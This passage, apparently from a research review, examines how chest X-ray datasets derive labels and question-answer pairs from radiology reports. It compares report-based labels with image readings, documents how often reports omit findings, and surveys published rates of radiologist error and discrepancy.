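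| The question included a finding that was not in the report | 3.3% | 4 |

If no question had more than one problem, 31 of the 120, or about a quarter, were faulty, even though GPT-4o could read the full text and wrote well-formed questions.

Most of the questions with several valid answers were about absent findings. If the radiologist wrote "no pneumothorax" and nothing about consolidation, GPT-4o might write "Which finding is absent?", store "pneumothorax" as the answer, and offer consolidation as one of the wrong options. The patient may well have no consolidation either. A sound question of this type needs three findings the patient does have as its wrong options, and many reports don't contain three positive findings.

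Pal and colleagues checked the questions against the original reports, removed comparisons, and deleted questions with several valid answers. They also refined the instructions, simplified the medical language and standardised the names of body parts. They later found two errors in a reader study of 300 questions.

The version that Pal and colleagues published in the proceedings of the 2026 Pacific Symposium on Biocomputing describes the review differently. In that version, one board-certified radiologist reviewed 520 questions in all, and the same four percentages apply to 220 questions that the radiologist classified after the team had refined its instructions and models. Those percentages give whole numbers of questions for a sample of 120 but not for 220, so the earlier account is more likely to be right about the sample size. The timing of the review matters more than the sample size,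 because if the review came after the refinement, a quarter of the questions were faulty at a later stage than the first account suggests.

The options can also give the answer away. *CXR-ContraBench* (2026), a benchmark that reuses ReXVQA, notes that its questions about a finding that is present also offer the denial of that finding as an option. Either "pleural effusion" or "no pleural effusion" must be true, so a model that guesses between them will be right half the time without using the image, compared with a quarter of the time for a random guess among all four options.

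### What the quality checks compared

The next table covers the published audits of generated questions. In most of them, the people checking had the report as their standard.

| Audit | Sample | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical-Diff-VQA | 1,700 pairs | Report | 1,657 correct (97.5%) |
| ReXVQA, first review | 120 questions | Mainly the report | About a quarter faulty |
| ReXVQA, alignment check | 200 questions | Image | 1 mismatch (0.5%) |
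| CliQ-RRG | 500 pairs | Report | 467 fully acceptable, 31 clinically acceptable, 2 hallucinated |

If the error rate that Hu and colleagues found holds across all 700,703 of their pairs, roughly 17,700 contradict the report they came from. Three people each judged a different portion of the 1,700 pairs, and their pass rates ranged from 95.0% to 98.9%, so part of the spread may come from how strict each person was.

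A trained system generated the CliQ-RRG question-answer pairs. It drafted a report from each image, added related medical knowledge, and passed the result to a language model that turned it into questions and answers. A radiologist with more than 20 years' experience then compared 500 pairs with the radiologist-written reports for the same images.

Raghaw and colleagues combine the first two categories into a "clinical reliability rate" of 99.6%, but the "clinically acceptable" category is generous. Of its 31 pairs, 21 had only minor wording problems. The other ten had missing findings (6), timing errors (2), the wrong severity (1) or the wrong side of the body (1). Counting those ten as unreliable lowers the rate to 97.6%.

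Even that is hard to reconcile with the system's other scores. When Raghaw and colleagues used CheXbert to compare the system's draft reports with the radiologists' reports, precision was 0.60, so about four in ten findings in the drafts were not in the radiologists' reports. The 500 pairs included a balanced share of positive findings, so we would expect dozens of contradictions, but the audit found only two. The team cautions that automatic scores for question-answer pairs may not be comparable with scores for ordinary reports, and relies mainly on the expert's judgement.

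Only the ReXVQA alignment check used the image as the standard. It found one mismatch in 200, which is a good result, though with so small a sample the true rate could be nearly 3%. The check also could not detect omissions.

### Questions that start from the image

A few datasets give the image a larger role. *Visual Question Answer evaluation dataset for MIMIC CXR* (Kiraly, Kohlberger and colleagues, 2025) describes 335 questions on 81 cases. According to PhysioNet, which hosts the dataset, a radiologist with 17 years' experience wrote each reference answer from the X-ray and the original report. The radiologist could correct the report, but one person working this way produces hundreds of answers, far fewer than the hundreds of thousands GPT-4o produced.

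Models that write questions can also use the image. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Synthesizing High-Quality Visual Question Answering from Medical Documents with Generator-Verifier LMMs*, used figures from medical journals. A model wrote a multiple-choice question from each figure, its caption and the text that refers to it. A second pass over the same material checked, among other things, that exactly one option was correct and that the question agreed with the image. Of 23,788 figures, 13,087 yielded a question that passed.

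Pal and colleagues did not give GPT-4o the images, whereas Huang and colleagues did provide images when generating questions. Huang and colleagues partly tested this choice by training models on questions written with and without access to the image. With access, average accuracy on six benchmarks rose from 54.3% to 54.8% for a small model and from 54.4% to 55.2% for a larger one. With their full set of instructions and checks, it reached 55.9% and 57.6%. These figures measure how useful the questions were for training, not how many were wrong.

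*RadImageNet-VQA* (Butsanets, Corbière and colleagues, 2026) does not use reports. Its captions for matching ("A [modality] scan of the [anatomy] showing [pathology]") and its questions come from templates filled with expert annotations of 750,000 CT and MRI images. Each image has only one pathology label, so a question about a second abnormality that the annotator did not record could still have a false "no" as its answer, as can happen when a report omits a finding.

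### A constructed report, step by step

The following report is an invented example. An intensive-care patient has a breathing tube, and the clinician has ordered a chest radiograph to check its position.

> **Indication:** Intubated patient. Check tube position.
> **Comparison:** Radiograph from yesterday.
> **Findings:** Tip of the endotracheal tube 4 cm above the carina. Small left pleural effusion, decreased since yesterday. No pneumothorax.
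> **Impression:** Endotracheal tube in good position. Small left pleural effusion, decreased since yesterday.

The carina is the point where the windpipe divides. Suppose the heart is clearly enlarged on the film, but the radiologist did not mention it because the clinicians have known for weeks. The table shows what the methods above would produce from the report.

| Output | Stored content | Compared with the image |
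|---|---|---|
| Label: support devices | Present | Correct |
| Label: pleural effusion | Present | Correct |
| Label: pneumothorax | Blank, converted to absent | Correct |
| Label: cardiomegaly | Blank, converted to absent | False |
| Text to reproduce | The findings and impression | Omits the heart; "decreased since yesterday" requires the earlier film |
| Template: "Is there enlarged cardiac silhouette?" | No | False |
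| Template on size: is the heart wider than half the chest? | Yes | Correct, and in conflict with the row above |
| Language model: "Where is the tip of the endotracheal tube?" | Above the carina | Correct |
| Language model: "How has the left pleural effusion changed?" | It has decreased | One image cannot answer this |
| Language model: "Which finding is absent?", with consolidation among the other options | Pneumothorax | Consolidation may be absent too |

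The impression mentions neither pneumothorax nor cardiomegaly, so both labels are left blank and counted as negative. This is correct for pneumothorax, which the radiologist looked for and ruled out in the findings, but wrong for cardiomegaly. The two blanks look the same in the label file.

For example, a report might say "small left pleural effusion, decreased since yesterday". Training a model to reproduce the report rewards it for writing "decreased" after "small left pleural effusion". Without yesterday's film, the model can only learn how often radiologists use that word in such reports. Training a model to match images with reports teaches it to match the image to text that includes "decreased since yesterday".

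Medical-Diff-VQA would supply yesterday's film, so the question about the effusion is fair. Suppose yesterday's report mentioned a moderate effusion and an enlarged heart, while today's mentions a small effusion and leaves out the heart. The stored answer about change could correctly say that the effusion went from moderate to small. It could also say that the later image is "missing the finding of cardiomegaly", a phrase from the dataset's example, even though the heart is as large as it was the day before.

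Whether an audit catches these errors depends on what the checker can see. A checker with only the report would accept "decreased" because the radiologist wrote it, and might accept "no" for the enlarged heart because nothing in the text contradicts it. A checker with only today's image would reject the "no" but could not tell whether the effusion had decreased.

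## What do reports leave out?

To count omissions, one radiologist looks at the image without the report and records which findings on a fixed list are present, and another reader records which findings the report mentions. Because a person reads the report, this comparison mostly avoids the extraction errors that caused most of the wrong labels in Rafferty and Rajan's audit.

Several teams have measured what chest radiograph reports leave out. The gaps they found are large, but their size depends on the finding, the section of the report used and, to a surprising degree, who read the image.

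### Two rates from the same omissions

In *Positive-Unlabeled Preference Optimization For Chest X-ray Report Generation*, Kobayashi, Ramesh and colleagues (2026) estimated how often reports omit findings, because their new training method needed that estimate. Two radiologists reviewed 332 radiographs from CheXpert and rated three findings on a scale from "definitely absent" to "definitely present". A finding counted as present if either radiologist rated it probably or definitely present. The team then checked whether the original report mentioned it in its findings or impression section.

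| Finding | Images on which a radiologist saw it | Reports that don't mention it | Omissions | Omission rate | Hidden positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pleural effusion | 142 | 81 | 16 | 16/142 = 11.3% | 16/81 = 19.8% |
| Atelectasis | 55 | 213 | 21 | 21/55 = 38.2% | 21/213 = 9.9% |
| Cardiomegaly | 32 | 195 | 14 | 14/32 = 43.8% | 14/195 = 7.2% |

The omission rate divides the number of omissions by the number of images that show the finding, and the hidden positive rate divides it by the number of reports that don't mention the finding. Effusion therefore has the lowest omission rate and the highest hidden positive rate. It was common in this sample and radiologists usually mentioned it, so only 81 reports didn't, and 16 of those (20%) were omissions. Enlarged hearts were rare, and 195 reports didn't mention one, of which 14 (7%) were omissions.

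A developer who converts silence about cardiomegaly to "absent" would be right for 181 of the 195 silent reports, but would also label 14 of the 32 enlarged hearts as negative. The labels therefore look good if a paper gives only the hidden positive rate (14 of 195) and poor if it gives only the omission rate (14 of 32).

It can be unclear whether a report denies a finding or doesn't mention it. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *CLEAR*, relabelled reports from MIMIC-CXR and found only a vague distinction between "negative" and "unmentioned" in the existing labels. Fytas, Selby and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Clinical Relevance in Chest X-ray Machine Learning*, had two radiologists label the same 650 reports from Cambridge, England. One recorded an explicit denial of atelectasis in 2 reports and the other in 34. Such choices change how many reports are counted as not mentioning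 a finding, and therefore the hidden positive rate.

The Columbia figures have other weaknesses. The 43.8% figure is based on only 32 enlarged hearts, so its 95% confidence interval runs from about 28% to 61%. The team also chose radiographs partly by what a labeler had extracted about effusion from the original report. This choice affects how many reports in the sample mention an effusion, and therefore the omission rate. The hidden positive rate is less affected by this choice because it uses only reports that don't mention the finding. Four radiologists enrolled, but the team kept only the two who supplied more than five annotations.

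Counting a finding when either reader saw it also raises the omission rate, because one radiologist's doubtful call is enough to create an omission. *Interpretation of Thoracic Radiography Shows Large Discrepancies*, a study of emergency chest radiographs, counted a finding as potentially missed if at least one board-certified radiologist detected it but the consensus of a group of radiology residents was that it was absent. By that count, the residents missed roughly 20–30% of effusions, pneumonias and pneumothoraces, even though they were reading the images themselves. An 11% omission rate for effusion could therefore come entirely from disagreement between readers.

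### Which findings go missing

Two earlier studies cover more findings. *Caveats in Generating Medical Imaging Labels from Radiology Reports* (Olatunji, Yao and colleagues, 2019) used 1,000 chest X-ray studies, most of which had at least one finding in the report. One group of radiologists labelled the images and another labelled the reports. In the table, the image labels are the reference standard, so the omission rate is one minus the recall of the report labels.

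| Finding | On the image | In the report | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any abnormality | 728 | 683 | 0.72 | 0.67 |
| Cardiomegaly | 121 | 37 | 0.35 | 0.11 |
| Consolidation | 143 | 257 | 0.36 | 0.63 |
| Foreign body or medical device | 186 | 81 | 0.98 | 0.43 |

Jain, Smit and colleagues (2021), in *VisualCheXbert*, compared image labels with report labels for the 500 studies in the CheXpert test set. The image labels were the majority vote of five radiologists, and one radiologist labelled the impression of each report. Some of the impression labels were "uncertain", so Jain and colleagues calculated kappa twice, first counting every uncertain label as disagreeing with the image label, then counting every one as agreeing. The counts below treat uncertain labels as agreeing.

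| Finding | On the image | On the image only | In the impression only | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lung opacity | 264 | 100 | 50 | 0.40 to 0.41 |
| Support devices | 261 | 53 | 13 | 0.74 |
| Enlarged cardiomediastinum | 253 | 223 | 5 | −0.05 to 0.10 |
| Atelectasis | 153 | 75 | 31 | −0.01 to 0.46 |
| Cardiomegaly | 151 | 101 | 15 | 0.29 to 0.34 |
| Pleural effusion | 104 | 11 | 65 | 0.51 to 0.61 |
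| Edema | 78 | 26 | 49 | 0.34 to 0.49 |
| No finding | 62 | 38 | 40 | 0.29 |

Reports omit enlarged hearts most consistently, at a rate of 89% in the first table, 67% in the second (101 of 151) and 44% in the Columbia study. They omit effusion least often, at 11% in both the Stanford test set (11 of 104) and the Columbia study. Atelectasis is in between, at 49% (75 of 153) in the Stanford test set and 38% in the Columbia study.

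Reports are reliable about the devices they mention, but they leave many out. Nearly every device mentioned in Olatunji and colleagues' reports was on the image, but the reports omitted 57% of the devices that the image readers saw. At Stanford, the omission rate was 20%. Positive device labels are therefore safe to use, but it is not safe to label a device as absent just because the report doesn't mention it.

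By contrast, Olatunji and colleagues' report readers found consolidation in 257 studies, while the image readers found it in only 143. In Cambridge, Fytas and colleagues also found that the image labels were not positive for 93 of the 148 consolidations in the reports. The senior radiologist who reviewed those disagreements explained that consolidation is hard to tell from other causes of a whitish area without the patient's history. An image reader may record "lung opacity" for what the reporting radiologist called consolidation, though both may have seen the same thing.

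The panel also could not see many of the effusions and cases of edema described in the Stanford impressions. The radiologists who wrote the impressions had earlier films and used phrases such as "trace residual" for fluid that a reader with only one image would not report.

### Normal or abnormal

Olatunji and colleagues also compared the readings on whether each study was abnormal. In 239 studies, only the image readers found an abnormality, and in 194, only the report readers did. The readings agreed on the other 567 studies, 489 of them abnormal and 78 normal.

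Agreement on 57% of studies is no better than chance. The image readers called 72.8% of the studies abnormal and the report readers 68.3%. Two unrelated sets of labels with those rates would agree on 0.728 × 0.683 + 0.272 × 0.317 = 58% of studies. Kappa is therefore about −0.04. The F1 of 0.69 that Olatunji and colleagues give for this category looks good only because most of the studies were abnormal.

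The choice of studies partly explains the low agreement. Olatunji and colleagues call their set challenging, and it contains few clear films, on which both groups would easily have agreed. Their image readers also recorded things that reporting radiologists often ignore, such as worn spines. On Stanford's test set, the kappa for "No finding" is still only 0.29. The panel considered 62 studies clear. The impression reader marked 24 of those as clear, along with 40 others that the panel did not.

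### What the labelling instructions added

Some of the Stanford omissions come from how the team set up the comparison. The radiologist who labelled the impressions was told to mark only the most specific finding and leave broader categories blank, while the panel reading the images marked every category that applied. So an impression that mentioned edema would get a positive label for edema and a blank for lung opacity, although edema is a kind of lung opacity.

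This rule can explain only a minority of the 223 studies in which the panel saw an enlarged cardiomediastinum and the impression label was negative, although Jain and colleagues suggest it as the explanation. The rule leaves that category blank when the impression is positive for cardiomegaly, and by their counts at most 65 impressions were positive (50 that the panel agreed with and 15 that it did not). In the other 158 or more studies, the radiologists had probably written nothing about an enlarged heart. For lung opacity, the rule could account for all 100 mismatches, because several common findings belong to that category.

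The Stanford comparison also used only the impression. In one of its cases, the radiologist had described an enlarged heart under findings and not repeated it in the impression, so the label became "negative". Fytas and colleagues measured how often the two sections differ by having radiologists label them separately for 735 MIMIC-CXR studies:

| Finding | Positive in the findings | Positive in the impression |
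|---|---|---|
| Cardiomegaly | 188 | 101 |
| Atelectasis | 179 | 98 |
| Support devices | 235 | 132 |
| Pleural effusion | 182 | 161 |
| Fracture | 41 | 22 |
| Pneumonia | 36 | 54 |

Nearly half of the enlarged hearts recorded in the findings section are left out of the impression. Pneumonia appears more often in the impression, probably because it is a diagnosis and radiologists write their interpretation there. Agreement between the two sections, measured by kappa, averaged 0.31 across atelectasis, consolidation, lung opacity and effusion, although the same radiologist had written both.

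These counts allow a rough correction of the Stanford figure. If about 54% of the enlarged hearts that radiologists describe reach the impression, as in the MIMIC-CXR studies, the 50 that reached it at Stanford imply about 93 in the full reports. The omission rate for cardiomegaly would then fall from 67% to just under 40%, close to the 44% that the Columbia team found by searching both sections. The correction uses a ratio from another hospital, but it suggests that reading only the impression accounts for a good part of the gap, and that the omission rate would still be large if the full reports were read.

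### Labels that match the text but not the image

In *Exploring large scale public medical image datasets* (2019), the radiologist Oakden-Rayner looked at 50 randomly chosen images for each label in ChestX-ray14 and judged whether each image showed the labelled finding. He applied a lenient rule, which accepted a label if the image could plausibly show the finding, and a clinical rule, which was closer to what he would accept in practice. The table gives the share of labels that were right. The figures in the text column come from Wang and colleagues, who had checked their labelling program against reports.

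| Label | Against report text | Against the image, lenient rule | Against the image, clinical rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cardiomegaly | 100% | 70% | 52% |
| Atelectasis | 99% | 80% | 50% |
| Nodule | 96% | 76% | 64% |
| Pleural effusion | 93% | 74% | 70% |
| Pneumothorax | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Normal | 87% | 76% | 62% |
| Emphysema | – | 14% | 10% |

Almost every atelectasis label agreed with the report text, but half did not fit the image by the clinical rule. The two figures are not directly comparable, because Wang and colleagues measured agreement with the text on a different collection, Open-i. Part of the gap may exist because the labeling program works less well on the NIH reports.

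The problem with the emphysema labels arose in extraction. The program did not distinguish emphysema, which usually means damaged, over-inflated lungs, from "subcutaneous emphysema", which means air under the skin, and 86% of the images with the label showed air under the skin.

A pneumothorax label can be medically right and still useless for teaching a model what a pneumothorax looks like. In 80% of the positive cases, the patient already had a chest drain, a tube that lets the air out, and the lung often no longer looked collapsed. Among the cases without a drain, only 60% of the labels were right. The 90% in the table therefore comes mostly from treated patients, and a model could match many of these labels by recognising the tube.

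Oakden-Rayner checked only whether the labels on each image were right, which can reveal missing findings only when the label is "normal". Of the 50 images with that label, 12 were not normal by the lenient rule and 19 by the clinical one. These errors include both omissions by radiologists and findings that the program failed to extract.

He also relied on a single reading, and his images were poorer than those the reporting radiologists had. The public files have about 255 shades of grey, compared with 3,000 or more in the originals, and the heart often appeared as a solid white shape that hid anything behind it. Some of the labels he rejected may therefore have been correct.

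### Why radiologists leave findings out

Nobody has counted the reasons for mismatches between reports and images in a representative sample. Olatunji and colleagues had two radiologists review selected mismatches. Jain and colleagues had a radiologist review the 500 Stanford studies, but published only examples and comments on the largest counts. In *Analyzing Information Disparities across Modalities in Mortality Prediction* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2025), a radiologist compared 40 randomly chosen radiographs of intensive-care patients with their reports and listed what the reports didn't document. The explanations in these studies fall into five groups.

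**The finding is irrelevant to the clinician's question.** Olatunji and colleagues' reviewers attributed the overwhelming majority of disagreements to findings that would not change what the clinician does, such as staples, catheters, monitor leads, and signs of age like spinal arthritis and calcium deposits. Jain and colleagues' radiologist gave the same reason for reports omitting enlarged hearts. Intensive-care patients often have repeated radiographs, and radiologists don't consistently mention an enlarged heart unless it has changed significantly.

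Oakden-Rayner found a similar habit in MURA, a Stanford collection of arm, hand and shoulder radiographs. The radiologists marked each study "normal" or "abnormal" while writing their usual report. He compared their labels with his own reading of 714 cases and found that they had marked 92% of fractures as abnormal, but only 60% of degenerative joint disease. The Stanford team told him that many radiologists took "normal" to mean "normal for age".

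Reports can leave out findings that the clinician already knows about. Some consist of little more than "no change compared to previous". Kim and colleagues used each patient's last suitable radiograph from the intensive-care stay, by which time radiologists had often described the abnormalities several times. Many of the undocumented effusions and areas of atelectasis appeared in the report only as "stable findings". *Artificial intelligence-assisted double reading of chest radiographs* describes software that compared images with reports at a general hospital and an oncology centre. In a random sample of 529 cases in which image and report differed, 94 reports (17.8%) contained phrases such as "known extensive disease". The referring doctor understands such a phrase, but a labeler cannot tell from it which findings the image shows.

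**The finding is borderline.** A heart may be slightly too large or an effusion barely visible, and radiologists differ on when to call these abnormal. The patient's posture, a shallow breath or a fold of fat can mimic or hide an abnormality. Doubt can also add findings to a report, because some radiologists mention a possible abnormality with a caveat where an image reader would mark it absent.

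If a radiologist mentions an abnormality only in the findings section, a dataset that takes its labels from the impression will miss it. Labels taken from the full report would include it.

Some findings are missing from reports because the radiologist overlooked them. Jain and colleagues give one clear case, in which a reviewing radiologist concluded that the report had missed an effusion. Olatunji and colleagues call outright errors rare, and the double-reading study supports this. Its software disagreed with the report in 5,289 of 25,104 examinations. An external radiologist reviewed all 5,289 and found clinically relevant unreported findings in 47, or 0.2% of all the examinations.

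That figure is probably too low. The radiologist spent about three seconds on the average case and saw only the examinations that the software had flagged, so the figure excludes anything that both the software and the reporting radiologist missed. Even if there were several times as many oversights, they would explain only a small part of the omissions at Stanford.

Radiologists leave most findings out on purpose, and their reports can still be good medicine. But the missing findings aren't all trivial. Those listed by Kim and colleagues' radiologist include severe cardiomegaly, emphysema, and air in the central chest. The team also trained a model to predict death within 30 days of discharge. Its AUC was 0.816 when it used only a summary of the discharge note. Adding the radiology report lowered the AUC to 0.804, while adding the radiograph instead raised it to 0.843. The image evidently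 contains useful information that the report lacks, though the model may have picked up general frailty or body build, which radiologists are seldom asked to describe.

### How much depends on who reads the image

All of these omission rates are correct only if the image reader is right. Fytas and colleagues' Cambridge study is the best study for checking this because it gives each reader's results separately. Two consultant radiologists labelled 650 radiographs without seeing the report or the patient's history, and a senior radiologist settled their disagreements. The two consultants also labelled the reports without seeing the images.

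Across 12 findings, the settled image labels contained 794 positives. One consultant's report labels were negative for 469 of them (59%), counting unmentioned findings as negative. By these figures, radiologists in Cambridge left out more than half of the visible findings. Of the 618 positive report labels, 245 (40%) were negative on the image.

One of the two consultants marked cardiomegaly on 153 of the 650 images and the other on 21. After the senior radiologist settled their disagreements, the count was 21. Between 17 and 19 reports mentioned an enlarged heart, so the reports appear to have left out little. If the senior radiologist had accepted the first consultant's 153, the omission rate would have been at least 88%, close to the 89% that Olatunji and colleagues reported.

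The same consultant who had seen so many enlarged hearts marked atelectasis in 44 images, and the other marked it in 165. The settled labels match the second consultant's totals exactly for present, uncertain and absent, so the senior radiologist apparently sided with that reader throughout. The reports left out 123 of those 165 positives, or 75%. But they mention atelectasis in at least 58 studies, more than the 44 in which the first consultant saw it. Whether the reports mention atelectasis too rarely or too often therefore depends on which consultant's labels are used as the reference.

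The radiologists who read the 735 MIMIC-CXR images marked cardiomegaly on 27 and 9 of them, whereas the findings sections report it in 188. The image readers, who had neither the history nor earlier films, probably set a much stricter threshold than the reporting radiologists in Boston. If the image readers' labels were taken as ground truth, the reporting radiologists would appear to have hardly ever omitted an enlarged heart and to have mentioned many that weren't there.

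The Stanford test set has the most reliable reference labels of these studies, because a majority of five radiologists decided each one. It supports the view that radiologists often omit enlarged hearts, though the exact rate depends on the threshold and the section of the report. The estimate for effusion is more certain. The Cambridge consultants agreed on effusion more than on the other common findings, with a kappa of 0.67 compared with 0.15 for atelectasis, and two different sets of readers found an omission rate of 11%. Both sets read images from the same hospital, so the rate could differ elsewhere.

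## When is the report itself wrong, or based on more than the image?

Omission rates treat the image reader as right and the report as incomplete. But the author of the report usually knew the patient's history and had earlier scans to compare, so sometimes the image reader is the one who is mistaken, and sometimes neither is. When a radiologist went through the 500 Stanford studies for Jain and colleagues, three of the mismatches had quite different explanations:

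| Impression | Panel reading the image | Reviewing radiologist's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| "cannot exclude mild interstitial pulmonary edema", with no mention of an effusion | Effusion present | The report was in error |
| "possible small right pleural effusion" | Effusion absent | The effusion was borderline |
| "decreased pulmonary edema" | Edema absent | The author knew from an earlier study or report that there had been more edema |

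If the panel is the reference standard, all three impressions get a wrong label, though only the one that left out the effusion was a mistake.

Brady (2016), in *Error and discrepancy in radiology*, reserves "error" for cases in which the right answer is beyond dispute and the radiologist should have reached it. Many supposed errors are reasonable differences of opinion, which Brady prefers to call "discrepancies". A second opinion can establish a discrepancy, but establishing an error takes further evidence, such as findings from an operation or biopsy, or a clear consensus of other radiologists. Most published "error rates" are discrepancy rates, with a reviewer's judgement of how serious each discrepancy was.

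### Where the few-percent figure comes from

Radiologists are often said to make errors in 3–5% of the studies they report. *RADAR* (Sun, Jagtiani and colleagues, 2026) cites that range from Brady, who took it from the radiologist Leonard Berlin. The underlying studies examined everyday work. University of Texas researchers found errors in 4.4% of the readings they reviewed from six community hospitals. A trial of RADPEER, in which radiologists grade one another's reports, found error rates of 3–3.5% across more than 20,000 examinations. A study of 26 radiologists and 6,703 cases found a rate of 3.5%.

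Brady also cites Berlin for an error rate of 30%, and the two figures are compatible. L. Henry Garland, a Californian radiologist who drew attention to reading errors in the 1950s, explained why using an example of 100 films, ten of which show disease. A radiologist who misses disease on three of the ten and sees it on two healthy films is wrong on 5% of all the films but has missed 30% of the diseased ones.

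The recent study *Retrospective comparison of three commercial artificial intelligence algorithms* shows the same effect for bleeding inside the skull. Two radiologists and three programs read 3,902 examinations, 176 of which turned out to show a bleed. The programs flagged 24 bleeds that the first radiologist had missed, which is 14% of the bleeds and 0.6% of the examinations. The second radiologist caught 16 of these but also missed the other eight.

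Studies differ as much in how they define an error as in the denominator they use. In *Image Interpretation Discrepancy Rates Measured by External Peer Review* (2013), experienced academic radiologists re-read 200 to 300 randomly chosen cases from each of 42 radiologists. The 3.5% error rate includes gross errors and misses of apparent findings. It excludes overdiagnosis and subtle misses that made no difference to care, although either would put a wrong label in a dataset.

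Other studies used harder cases or counted smaller differences. *Accuracy of Provisional Reports by Radiology Residents on Call* and a study reported in the trade publication Diagnostic Imaging both checked trainees' on-call readings. *Discrepancies between community interpretations and emergency radiology re-interpretation of imaging exams* (Crone, VanZant and colleagues, 2025) compared community hospitals' reports on injured patients with second readings at an Indiana trauma centre. AuntMinnie's *Second image interpretations change patient management* covers Rosenkrantz and colleagues' meta-analysis of 29 studies of second readings.

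| Study | Cases | Any discrepancy | Serious discrepancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic Imaging | 153,420 after-hours readings by trainees, including plain films and ultrasound | 1.4% | – |
| *Accuracy of Provisional Reports by Radiology Residents on Call* | 993 urgent CT and MRI examinations read by trainees | 14.5% | 5.6% |
| Crone and colleagues | 301 examinations, mostly CT, of transferred trauma patients | 24.9% | 8.6% |
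| Rosenkrantz and colleagues, in AuntMinnie | 12,676 second readings | 32.2% | 18.6% |

"Serious" here means that the discrepancy changed, or would have changed, the patient's treatment or further tests. The rates in the two trainee studies differ tenfold, and part of the reason must be that plain films are quicker to read than an emergency CT. Second readings at specialist centres have the highest rates, but those centres mostly see complicated patients.

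The rate of discrepancies also depends on whether the second reader can see the first report. Crone and colleagues cite a pooled analysis in which second readers found major discrepancies in 2.0% of cases when they could see it and 12.1% when they could not. Some of that gap may come from reluctance to criticise colleagues, a view that *A workstation-integrated peer review quality assurance program* mentions. The paper also gives two other explanations, that routine work contains many normal films and that researchers ask their readers to record more findings than a clinical report would.

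In the meta-analysis by Rosenkrantz and colleagues, when two readings of an examination differed, the second was the accurate one 90.5% of the time. Radiologists also disagree with their own earlier reports. Brady describes a Massachusetts General Hospital study in which three specialists re-read 60 abdominal CT scans, half of which they had reported themselves, without seeing the original reports. They had major disagreements with their colleagues' reports in 26% of cases and with their own in 32%. Some of these disagreements were probably not errors.

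Some reports differ only in style. In *Reporting Practice Matters* (Jeong, Li and colleagues, 2026), a language model rewrote reports to follow other common reporting habits, such as leaving out most normal findings. Radiologists judged that 98.8% of 480 rewritten reports would lead to the same clinical decisions as the originals. A labeler would still treat them differently, because dropping "no pleural effusion" turns an explicit negative into a blank.

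If the 3.5% rate of serious reading errors from external peer review applied to MIMIC-CXR, about 8,000 of its 227,835 studies would contain one. This is only a rough estimate, because the rate comes from other hospitals and a mixture of scans. Omissions were much more common in the Stanford test set, where, in 101 of the 500 studies (20%), the panel saw an enlarged heart but the impression labels were negative for it.

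### Not seen, or seen and misread

According to Brady, 60–80% of radiologists' errors are perceptual, meaning the radiologist didn't notice an abnormality that others could later see. In the remaining 20–40%, the radiologist saw the abnormality but misjudged what it was or how much it mattered.

If a radiologist misses an effusion, it usually ends up labeled "absent". Misreading a finding can produce two wrong labels. If the radiologist mistakes pneumonia for atelectasis, the study gets a false positive for atelectasis and a false negative for pneumonia.

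Brady reproduces a more detailed breakdown by Kim and Mansfield, who classified 1,269 errors from problem-case conferences at a US Army medical centre. In 42%, the abnormality was visible but the radiologist didn't report it. In 22%, the radiologist found one abnormality and stopped looking for others. In another 9%, the radiologist attributed a finding to the wrong cause. Someone had caught these errors and thought them worth discussing, so the proportions may differ in ordinary work.

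In 6% of the cases, the radiologist had relied on the previous report and repeated its mistake. This matters more for datasets than the percentage suggests. CheXpert averages more than three images per patient, and a developer who checks whether a patient's labels agree would miss a mistake that one radiologist copied from another.

Whether a missed finding was visible at all can be hard to settle afterwards. Brady cites a study of earlier mammograms from women who were later diagnosed with breast cancer. Reviewers who didn't know the outcome saw signs of cancer on 41% of them, and reviewers who did know saw signs on 75%. In *Enabling earlier detection of spinal lesions in CT imaging with artificial intelligence*, a program marked malignant spinal lesions in 37 patients before any report mentioned them. The reviewing radiologist could see 25 of the lesions clearly and thought the original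 reader had probably overlooked them. The other 12 could not be identified without the program's help. It is hard to call those 12 omissions, since an unaided expert didn't see them either. (The team had excluded 163 of the 200 cases the program flagged, so the study can't show how common either kind is.)

### Software that re-reads the films

*Artificial intelligence-assisted double reading of chest radiographs* is the largest of these comparisons of chest radiographs with their reports. The software flagged a possible missed finding in 20.1% of 19,637 radiographs at a general hospital in Tilburg and in 24.6% of 5,467 at the Netherlands Cancer Institute in Amsterdam. An external radiologist, who worked for the software's vendor, narrowed the flagged cases down to 47. The hospitals' own radiologists confirmed 35 of these as clinically relevant misses, 21 in Tilburg and 14 in Amsterdam, or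 about one in 150 of the flagged cases and 0.1% of all the radiographs.

The 35 consisted of 25 nodules, six small pneumothoraces and four consolidations. One pneumothorax was in a 20-year-old man with chest pain, whose film the radiologist had reported as normal.

The hospitals rejected the other 12, a quarter of what remained after the vendor's radiologist had thrown out more than 5,000 false alarms. In seven, the finding was not clearly there. In three, the hospital already knew about the finding from earlier scans and it had not changed. In the last two, the finding was real but clinically unimportant.

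The 0.1% is a minimum for a narrow class of errors. Only a short list of findings could trigger a review, mainly nodules, consolidation, pneumothorax, free air, rib fractures and misplaced devices. The list did not include enlarged hearts or effusions. The study also excluded bedside films, which tend to come from the sickest patients. The method catches only missed findings. If a radiologist described a cancer but called it benign, the software would find the nodule in both the image and the report and would not flag it. The rate also depends on the denominator. The reports mentioned a nodule or mass in 1,224 examinations, so the 25 missed ones are about 2% of all the nodules that either the radiologists or the software found.

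Studies with looser criteria found more missed abnormalities. The same paper cites one in which software and reviewers found relevant ones on 2.4% of 4,208 films reported as normal, and another that found clinically important ones on 11.3% of 2,407 films.

Disagreement between software and a report is weak evidence that the report is wrong. *AI in Lung Nodules on Chest CT* compared a program's output with the reports on 650 chest CT scans. The two agreed on the presence, number, size and location of nodules in 104 scans. A thoracic radiologist reviewed the other 546 and sided with the report in all but two.

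### What attending physicians correct

In teaching hospitals, a trainee often writes a preliminary report, then an attending (a fully qualified supervising radiologist) reviews the scan and issues the final report. The differences between the two versions show what the attending thought needed changing. Sun and colleagues built RADAR from 50 abdominal CT scans from the emergency department of Harborview Medical Center in Seattle. GPT-4o listed the differences, and an attending radiologist removed the wrong ones and added those it had missed. An experienced radiologist then judged each of the 255 edits against the scan.

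Two-thirds of the edits (171) added something to the report, 55 corrected a statement and 29 clarified one. The radiologist rated 184 edits as negligible, 52 as moderate and 19 as critical for the patient.

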